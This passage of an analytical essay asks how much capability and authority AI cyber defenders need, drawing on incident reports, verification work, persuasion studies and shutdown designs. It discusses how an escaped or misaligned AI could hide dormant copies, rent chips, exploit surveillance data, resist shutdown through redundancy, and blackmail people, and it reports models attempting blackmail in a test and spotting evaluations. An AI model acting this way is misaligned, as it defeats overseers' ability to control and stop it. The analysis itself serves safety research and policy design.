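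Hugging Face's staff had first tried to do this with leading commercial models. Investigating an attack meant showing the model the attackers' actual commands, and the AI companies' filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it, but adds that its experience is no argument against safety measures on commercial models. The programmer Willison went further, calling the incident the best case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

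The blocked requests show that defensive and offensive work can look alike, but not that they require the same skills. A detective can watch a film of a burglary and see everything the burglar did without knowing how to pick the lock. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to understand a record of a past attack, not to break into anything. GLM-5.2 was also an open-weight model, and these have generally trailed the best closed models by some months. So an AI that was probably weaker than the attacking AIs helped work out what they had done, with people directing it and a complete record to read. Van Merwijk's symmetry thesis, that a defender must be able to do whatever the attacker can, gives no reason to expect this.

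This is only one case, and an easy one in some respects. The intruders wanted the answers to a test, and they got them before Hugging Face shut them out. An attacker that wanted to stay hidden for a year, or to destroy the records before anyone could read them, would have left a weaker defender much less evidence.

After the incident, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts considered high-risk, and that in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, it refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking who is asking makes sense when the wording of a request gives no clue to its purpose. But a company that finds an intruder in its network without having applied for approval may have the same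 trouble Hugging Face had.

### Software that provably cannot crash

The best evidence that defence can rely on skills other than an attacker's comes from formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude.) Such proofs used to take experts years for a single project.

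The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software, feeding it huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Even years of fuzzing cover only a tiny share of what an attacker might send, because the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem turned the existing tests into mathematical statements that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program would finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Claude then wrote the proofs, covering 239 tests according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

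The proofs cover the compiled program, which is the set of instructions the chip runs, so a mistake introduced in translating the source code would also come to light. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. The proof for one program of 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to read it because a separate program checks every step.

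A proof of this kind would rule out the overflow in the hospital's image program, whatever file an attacker sent. But it covers only the parts of a library that the tests reach, running on a model of a RISC-V chip under Linux. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what two firms believe is the first published proof to cover the entire run of an x86 program of a common type on Linux. The firms used leading AI models guided by human experts, and have so far announced a result for one program.

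A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. The hospital's records system might run smoothly while letting a receptionist open psychiatric notes that only doctors should see. Security researchers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break rules that are usually unwritten, so they rarely produce the signals, such as crashes, that automated tools rely on. The company tried four ways of finding them with AI, and the simplest worked best. Proving that there are none would require someone to write the rules down first. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding exactly what to prove and about which model of the program.

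The method can go further when a program has a precise specification, though few do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published zlib standard.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a limit to what the proofs would protect against. The intruders got in through features that ran code supplied with a dataset, then used stolen passwords to get further. Hugging Face would have had to forbid or isolate those features, because a proof that the software never crashes would not have changed them.

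### Could the AI that writes the proofs attack?

Protecting computers almost certainly requires the skills of an attacker. During the work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including security holes, and wrote repairs for them. An attempt to prove that a program never crashes will fail if the program can crash, and studying the failure often reveals the input that causes the crash. Proving software correct and searching it for flaws are therefore nearly the same activity until the last step. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit flaws in most software. Van Merwijk gives formal verification as an example of a skill very different from a hacker's. That is truer of the people who do it than of a general model like Claude, which can do both.

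Formal verification reduces how much people need to trust the AI. A misaligned model, however clever, cannot get a sound checker to accept a false proof. Like Buterin's bug finders, the model needs no control over the machines it protects. Once it has supplied a proof and a repair, people can switch it off and the software will stay protected. A defender that watches a country's networks and can cut off a power company requires far more trust.

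A hostile model could still do some harm. It could write a repair that fixed the crash but introduced a logic bug that no proof covered. If it chose what to prove, it could choose something true but useless, though the project limited that danger by starting from existing tests. People can ask another model to review the repairs, and they should decide for themselves what to prove. These precautions are much easier to apply to a few lines of code than to an AI making hundreds of decisions a minute during an attack.

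Cyber defence therefore gives mixed support to the claim that protecting against an attack takes the ability to carry one out. The claim is nearly right about skill. Any model that a company trains or buys to find and repair flaws at the level of Mythos Preview will also be able to exploit them, and a model that is excellent at repair but bad at attack remains hypothetical. The claim is much weaker about access, because the access a defender needs depends on the job. Repairing code takes a copy of the code. A penetration test takes a replica or the owner's permission for a few days. An investigator needs to read records, as GLM-5.2 did. Expelling a live intruder takes the power to change passwords and shut down machines during the attack, and stopping an attack at its source may require breaking into someone else's server.

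How often defenders need these more dangerous kinds of access depends partly on how much software they can repair in advance, and some software can't be repaired that way. Some hospital scanners and factory controllers run programs whose makers have gone out of business, and some can't be restarted without stopping the work they do. Zero Energy's builders designed a new network with security in mind, yet two models still broke into it in every attempt they finished. Until networks are more secure than that, somebody will have to watch for intruders and remove them.

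## Does defence require watching and persuading people?

To find a rogue AI or a rival's AI project early, a defender has to watch machines and people outside its own organization. A rogue AI would probably run on somebody else's computers, and a rival's project would be in another country.

### What would give a hidden AI away

An AI that has escaped from a laboratory needs chips to run on, so it has to rent them or break into machines that have them. Renting takes money and an account in somebody's name. The AI's copies have to communicate with one another, and it may hire people for jobs it can't do itself. These activities leave traces, and a secret project run by humans leaves larger ones because it needs a big data centre and engineers who talk to each other all day.

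A defender could look for any of these traces, but a defender with the wrong goals would find the same data useful.

| What the defender watches | What it might find | What a misaligned defender could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | A rented cluster running an AI that nobody admits to owning | Find poorly guarded chips where it could run copies of itself |
| Network traffic | A stolen model leaving a laboratory, or copies coordinating | Learn which traffic raises no alarm, and imitate it |
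| Purchases | Chips bought through shell companies | See who is buying the equipment to build a competing defender |
| Communications | Engineers discussing an undeclared project | Learn who wants to shut it down, and which of them have secrets |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an escaped AI breaking into camera feeds and private messages to blackmail or manipulate its opponents. A misaligned defender might already have access to both for its work. Models have already tried blackmail in a test that let them read a fictional company's email. A second system could monitor the defender, but it would need to see much of the same data.

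Even a monitor that starts with narrow data may end up needing more. It might check a million customers of cloud computing companies, ten of which are fronts for rogue AIs. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, investigators will have about 10,000 innocent customers to rule out. The quickest way is to look at what each customer's programs are doing, and then at whom the customer talks to. With that many cases, the investigators will also want an AI to do this work. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01%, there would be about 100 innocent customers, and a few people could telephone them. A more accurate first check can therefore greatly reduce how much private material a defender needs to see.

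### Spying on rival projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies heavily on intelligence about other countries' AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the training-data supplier Scale AI. It proposes the deterrence by sabotage that Carlsmith mentions, "mutual assured AI malfunction", against any AI project that threatens to dominate other states or escape control.

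States have to find a project before they can sabotage it, so the lowest rung of the escalation ladder is spying on developers' workplace messages, their staff's devices and their buildings. The next steps are stealing models and secretly spoiling their training, then open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, would be enough to spy on the projects at most companies. They also mention extorting insiders into tampering with a model, which is close to what they fear an escaped AI would do.

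The capabilities needed to watch people therefore overlap very heavily with those that are dangerous in a misaligned AI. The defender needs to hack to watch people, reads their private messages, and may use what it learns against individuals. Intelligence agencies can do all this with human staff, as they have for decades, but they may need a stronger AI as their targets become harder to break into.

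*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, doubts that such a standoff would last. The standoff works only if security at AI projects is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments look in and interfere. Rivals can probably see a lot now, because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips. But if AI makes it much easier to write secure software, as the proofs for open-source libraries suggest, governments could lose sight of one another's projects just when they most want to see them.

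Governments themselves are also a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might give a totalitarian regime unshakable control of its own country. The MIRI team prefers a worldwide system for monitoring and halting dangerous AI, and rates the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under that plan. But it rates the risk of the world getting stuck with a bad regime as medium, presumably because whoever could halt every AI project would be very powerful.

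### Would inspecting data centres be enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe much narrower kinds of monitoring. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences and would record every resale. Cameras designed to reveal tampering would confirm that the chips are still where their owners say, and inspectors would visit undeclared data centres spotted by satellite.

Chips could also report their own location. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a message from a server in Frankfurt within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of that server. The chip could delay its answer to seem further away, but it couldn't seem nearer. Timing the chip's replies to several servers would narrow its location to an area tens to hundreds of kilometres across, which is usually enough to identify the country.

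An AI could do some of the inspecting. It would read a project's code and commands on site and tell outsiders only whether the project had broken the rules, which would protect the owner's secrets better than a human inspector could. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative, but it would be a fairly safe use of a capable AI, because a misaligned inspector that could only answer yes or no would have trouble smuggling information out. It could still lie by clearing a forbidden project or condemning a permitted one.

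A misaligned system that ran this narrower monitoring would learn where the world's chips are, which would help it copy itself. But it wouldn't learn who its opponents were or what they were ashamed of, and people could do most of the monitoring themselves.

Inspection would be enough to find most large projects, at least for now. It is less useful for learning what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Inspection also becomes less useful as algorithms improve and projects need fewer chips.

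A rogue AI is harder to find because it may need only a small share of one data centre. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on monitoring the people who supply computing to AI agents, and on agent IDs, which would let a website check an agent's identity and reputation. A rogue AI could steal somebody else's ID, but websites that turned away agents without one would still make it harder for the AI to operate. Cloud companies already know who rents their chips, so each could check its own customers and report only the suspicious ones. No single system would then monitor everyone's purchases, traffic and messages. But an AI that rented a little computing from each of ten companies might look harmless to all of them.

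Inspectors would also miss copies that aren't running. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on many scattered devices and restart them once people relax. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Finding every copy could mean searching computers in millions of homes, and no government should want to give an AI that job. But a dormant copy can't do anything until it is run on powerful enough chips, so watching the chips may be a tolerable substitute for searching homes.

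A government that does less surveillance may have to respond to a rogue AI more crudely. Gruetzemacher's plan is to cut off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Defenders who know where the AI is running can switch off a few servers, but otherwise they may have to shut down a country's networks or, in the worst class of incident, its power supply, even though this could cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher describes detection as crucial and very difficult, though perhaps easier in the most extreme incidents, but the plan doesn't cover it.

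The case for giving a defender broad surveillance capabilities is therefore weak when the defender is looking for large projects and much stronger when it is looking for a small rogue AI that has already escaped. A country that catches rogue AIs before they leave the laboratory will need much less surveillance.

### Correcting false beliefs

Good security might push a hostile AI towards persuasion. Gruetzemacher describes work at RAND, an American think tank, on defences based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent AI could not get around. A hostile AI facing these defences would have to rely more on methods that might fail or expose it, such as talking people into helping. A defender could respond by detecting the manipulation, correcting the false beliefs it leaves behind, or winning public support for emergency measures.

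Researchers know most about correcting false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, which argued against it with evidence tailored to their version of the theory. Belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

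*Science* has since warned readers about problems in the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers screened participants inconsistently, and a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The conclusions seem to have survived. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, still show belief falling by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

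Other experiments support this. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of these conversations among 1,297 participants and found that the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American election. An AI that checked their claims lowered their confidence more than a simple statement that they were wrong did, and the firmest believers changed their views the most. The results did not differ significantly between an AI that appealed to their values and one that just gave them information.

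In an emergency the false beliefs would be new. In 2020 a rumour that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports research showing that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging. Ordinary chatbots do some of this already. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

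A chatbot that corrects falsehoods needs little authority, because it can wait for people to ask. It doesn't need to be very capable either. GPT-4 Turbo could do the job but was nowhere near able to take over a country, which puts it in what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot. But the chatbots in these experiments didn't have to compete with a hostile AI that was still talking to the same people.

### The same chatbot, arguing for the conspiracy

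In four studies reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and instructions | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for it |
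|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made hardly any difference, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Telling it to be accurate cut its success by about two thirds. In some of those conversations, it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it had about 64% of its usual effect, largely by choosing true facts that gave a false impression.

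The researchers had told all four newer models that they could invent evidence. Unlike the other three, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a strong model that won't readily promote such theories, but most of them hadn't.

Other results favoured the truth. In the first study, 16% of the people whom the AI argued out of a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, whereas a hostile AI's victims might not find out for months.

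The same model does both jobs about equally well, so the skills overlap almost completely. Requiring defenders to be accurate makes sense because honesty puts them at almost no disadvantage, whereas it would seriously hinder an attacker promoting something false. This requirement helps against people who misuse a model that follows it, but it gives much less protection if the model itself is disposed to mislead. It also helps less with questions that facts alone can't settle, including how much power a defender ought to have.

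### Persuasion by weight of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger study, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The most effective of eight strategies was to give people a lot of information, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, against 8.3 when the researchers only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

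The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the experiments.

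The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims, so a defender that slowed down to check its facts might lose little persuasiveness.

The same study suggests that a defender could detect manipulation by checking facts. The researchers used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). That AI had to recognise falsehoods but not persuade anyone, so its abilities overlap little with the dangerous ones. A detector that looked mainly for flattery or for arguments aimed at a person's weaknesses could miss a lot, because the most persuasive AIs relied mostly on presenting many facts. Costello and colleagues also point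 out that checking claims one by one won't expose an argument made of true but misleading statements.

A manipulation detector must also see people's conversations. If a government ran it, the government would be reading their messages, the most dangerous kind of surveillance in the table above. Buterin's proposal for an AI on each person's own device avoids this.

Persuasion doesn't require the largest models. Using a second model to pick the most promising of several replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Multiplying a model's computing power by ten added only about 1.6 points, which gives some reason to doubt that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. But the models in that study are now old. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language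 Models*, ran experiments with 19,145 people and found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which an earlier model had only matched. On immigration, a conversation moved about 20% of people to support a policy, compared with 13.5% for a video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the conversations typically had seven turns. Telling the models to rely on information made some of them more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 much less so, so the advantage of information may not apply to all models.

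All these studies used paid survey participants. Outside a survey, a hostile AI or a defender would first have to get people to listen.

### Winning support for an emergency

In an emergency, a defender might need people to disconnect their computers, put up with a power cut or back a new law. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a conversation with an AI could make people act. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to leading models about causes such as nuclear disarmament and could then sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The conversations averaged about seven minutes, and the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

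Of the eight strategies, giving people information was among the best at changing their minds but the worst at getting them to sign a petition. A mixture of techniques, including emotional appeals and asking for small commitments first, worked best for getting signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, while most signatures came from people who already agreed. Signing a petition is easy, so the results may not carry over to harder actions, such as leaving the heating off for a week.

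Mobilising people is more dangerous than correcting them. A chatbot has the least effect on what people do when it gives them accurate information, so a defender that wanted action would have a reason to use other techniques. A system that is good at getting people to support emergency measures would also be good at getting them to support more powers for itself. It could do so without saying anything false, by publicising every attack it had stopped and leaving out the false alarms. People who trust AI more are also easier for it to persuade, according to Costello and colleagues, and a defender that had visibly saved the country would have earned a great deal of trust.

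But governments ran public safety campaigns long before AI existed, and a defender doesn't need to write them. It could give officials its evidence, answer the public's questions, and leave ministers and journalists to argue about what to do. Governments can also prepare some measures before any crisis. Gruetzemacher thinks they could install automatic circuit-breakers for accidental failures now, with little political difficulty. The harsher measures against a deliberately hostile AI would need approval at the national security level, so the defender might mostly need to convince a handful of officials. Those officials would have little time and, unless they had another source, would be relying on the defender's own account of the threat.

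## Does defence require speed and broad authority?

Officials who have only minutes to approve an AI defender's actions may decide to let it act without approval. They could refuse, but that would weaken the defence to a degree that depends on how fast attacks move and how much of a network the defender has to control.

### How speed squeezes people out

Suppose an alarm at a hospital has a 10% chance of signalling a real attack. Cutting off the hospital's network costs £1 million in disruption, and a real attack left to run costs £20 million. An AI that cuts the network at once costs the hospital £1 million whether or not the attack is real. If a person who always judges correctly checks first, the hospital loses its network only when the attack is real, but the attack does some damage during the check.

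If the attack does a tenth of its damage in that time, checking first costs on average 0.1 × (£2 million + £1 million) = £0.3 million, so the hospital should wait. If a faster attack does nine tenths of its damage in that time, checking first costs 0.1 × (£18 million + £1 million) = £1.9 million, so the hospital should let the AI act alone. The AI is equally trustworthy in both cases, and only the speed of the attack differs.

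Volume has a similar effect. If an AI proposes 200 actions an hour and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one, ten analysts can keep up. An attack that prompts 2,000 proposals an hour would need a hundred analysts. Ten overworked analysts would probably start approving everything, so their review would delay the hospital's response without adding any judgement.

Security professionals already feel this pressure. Writing from the US Army's cyber institute, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) say in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that defenders are automating because attacks now move as fast as a language model can write. Aubley (2026) says in the title of an article, *Autonomous AI Defense*, that it is time to take AI "off the leash".

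It is less certain how many attacks are this fast. Dotterrer and colleagues date the first documented autonomous attack to September 2025, when Anthropic caught someone using Claude to break into several networks with little human direction. But SecurityWeek quotes the NCSC as saying in July 2026 that it had not yet seen an attack in the real world that was fully autonomous across the whole intrusion. The attack on Hugging Face that month came close to being one. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC expects such a rise, and in its November announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), it warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

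Fast attacks without human direction are also older than AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread on its own to somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who runs MalwareTech, registered a web address that turned out to be its kill switch. An earlier worm, Slammer, infected about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes in January 2003, too fast for any defence that needed human approval. But Microsoft had released patches for the flaws six months before Slammer and two months before WannaCry, so owners who had installed them didn't need to react quickly.

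The comparison with worms is only partly reassuring, because a worm does the same thing everywhere, while an AI agent can try another route when one is blocked. It may also use a flaw that nobody has fixed because nobody else knows about it. A fast defender would matter most against attacks like these.

### Access to whatever it protects

A defender can't quarantine a laptop unless it controls the laptop's network connection, and it can't expel an intruder who is using a stolen password unless it can change passwords. To spot a malicious program that is trying to hide, it usually has to run at a deeper level than that program does. The deepest level on an ordinary computer is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and every other program. Many security products therefore run partly in the kernel, where an error can stop the whole machine instead of closing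 a single program.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing new attack techniques. The file caused CrowdStrike's software to check a 21st item of data when it had been given only 20. The software tried to read memory it should not have, and because it ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines but about forty times as many as WannaCry had encrypted. Hospitals postponed operations and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

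Speed made this worse. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software until they had tested them, but CrowdStrike sent the files describing new attacks to everyone quickly, because attackers change their techniques quickly. It withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes, but this didn't help machines that were crashing before they could download the correction, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand.

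A misaligned AI with the same access as CrowdStrike's software could do deliberately, at a time of its choosing, what CrowdStrike did by accident. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages and to let customers delay them, but customers who delay have less protection against the newest attacks.

### Hard to disable, hard to stop

Intruders often try to switch off a network's security software before they do anything else. After the crash, Microsoft explained that security companies use the kernel partly because it helps them stop attackers from disabling their products, even attackers who have gained an administrator's powers. The owner's staff are administrators too, so some products also require a special password before anyone can remove them.

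A national AI defender would need stronger protection of this kind. Its owners might run copies in several data centres so that an enemy couldn't stop it by attacking one, and would want it to ignore forged shutdown orders. If its goals turned out to be wrong, the same precautions would protect it from its owners' attempts to stop it.

In its interim guidance on AI agents in general, the NCSC insists that owners should always be able to "pull the plug". Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, according to the agency, owners may need not only to end the program but also to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the servers where its underlying model runs. A country at war might not want its defender to depend on that connection, since the enemy could cut it too. But a country that ran the model locally would lose one way of stopping the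 system.

The owners could share the authority to give the stop order among several people. For example, five officials might hold keys, each with a 5% chance of being under the enemy's control and, separately, a 10% chance of being out of reach in a crisis.

| Keys needed to stop the defender | Chance that the enemy can stop it | Chance that its owners can't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 0.001% |
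| Any three | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost none | 41% |

Requiring three keys keeps both risks low, although gathering three officials takes time. So protecting a defender from its enemies doesn't have to prevent its owners from stopping it. But the calculation assumes that nobody interferes with the officials, and a defender that guards the government's networks might control their accounts and telephones. The stop order therefore has to travel by a route the defender can't control, which means the defender can't protect that route from enemies.

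### Britain's Cyber Shield

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) lists six functions that the NCSC thinks it will need for Cyber Shield, its planned system of "red" agents that probe and "blue" agents that defend. One is that the AI must be reliable and explainable enough for people to trust it with significant changes to live systems, which is a quality and not a power. The other five would need very different amounts of authority. The ratings in the table are judgements, and they did not come from the NCSC.

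| Function | Authority it would need |
|---|---|
| Scanning British networks for exposed weaknesses | Little, since the scans look from outside |
| Sharing what agents learn across organisations | Permission to read and pass on data from many organisations |
| Finding weaknesses and repairing or limiting them | Permission to change live systems |
| Blocking malicious sites nationwide | Power over what the whole country can reach |
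| Letting agents cooperate on national operations | Recognised standing inside many organisations at once |

According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair doesn't. The NCSC plans to test the agents first with government and critical industries but has given no timetable. In May, GCHQ's director had spoken of having the capability working within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

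The control would be "federated", meaning that each organisation would run its own agents within limits set by the owner, a government body or a regulator, and the agents would cooperate across organisations. A hospital could then forbid its agents to touch the intensive care unit, and one misbehaving agent could not act across the whole country. But the NCSC also wants agents that can "run national-level operations on behalf of the UK". These operations could conflict with local limits, for example by blocking an address that the hospital's equipment relies on. If the national side always prevails in such conflicts, the federation is mostly an administrative arrangement. And if most of the agents run on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as with Buterin's many guardians.

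The practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the plan but doubted that it could work as described. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old equipment and slow repair schedules would keep defence from running at true machine speed, and he also pointed to the cost for public bodies. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the weaknesses the scanners found. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, said that organisations are breached more often through weak passwords and careless configuration than through the sophisticated attacks the shield is meant to counter.

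None of them worried that the shield would have goals of its own. If they are right, for years it will be too weak to threaten anybody. But their objections could also be a reason to give it more authority. A hospital that can't replace its old scanners, or won't enforce good passwords, will have intruders in its network more often, and will need an AI that can expel them while the hospital is running.

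### Why defenders can't copy attackers

The NCSC tempered its own ambitions in September 2026, in *One does not simply defend agentically*. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the stolen password works or the malicious program reports back, and AI does well on tasks with such a signal.

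A defender often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after it changes a firewall, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack. Mistakes are also more serious for a defender. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a faulty repair can bring down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Martin reports Chismon's remark that some board members would see little difference between an attack that halts the company and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can't phone the attacker to complain.

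Other obstacles have nothing to do with computing. Heaton (2026) lists some in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*: getting the budget for a new server, finding a time when staff can install repairs, and winning approval for a change when nobody knows what it will break. An AI could argue for the money, the time and the approval, but it can't grant them unless somebody gives it control of the budget and the timetable.

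That is an argument for keeping a defender's authority small, from an agency with strong reasons to want a powerful defender. Small authority may still not be enough. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up, and he regards making autonomous defence safe as an unsolved research problem. In the meantime, he wants organisations to improve their security "the traditional way".

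Systems built by researchers show the same difference between attack and defence. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorted 47 offensive and 35 defensive AI systems by how much each could do without a person.

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make recommendations | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
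| 2 | Carry out parts of a job, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Carry out the whole job with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

They count every system at level 1 or above as having some power to execute actions, which includes 100% of the offensive systems and 85.7% of the defensive ones. The two groups differ far more at level 3, where the figures are 83.0% and 14.3%. Even where defensive systems could act, people mostly kept them to lower-risk tasks such as sorting alerts or carrying out repairs planned in advance.

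Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' caution about accidents and accountability, not to a lack of ability in the defensive agents. The figures show that most designers of defensive AI have so far chosen to keep people in charge, and that they could give the agents more autonomy with existing technology. But they don't establish how much autonomy a defender needs against a real attack, because the offensive systems often run in sealed test environments, where mistakes harm no one.

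### What a person can add in one minute

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the person's only information comes from the machine. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane, which was descending towards its base, as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

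The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The plane's identification signal had probably failed. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

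On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the crew saw a false ballistic missile on its screens and received an order to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the campaign, according to the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, and probably hit them all. The other two of the system's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Iraqi air force never took off, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Any defender that watches a great deal of innocent traffic for a rare enemy faces the same risk of attacking friends, and a national network defender would watch far more traffic than a Patriot battery does.

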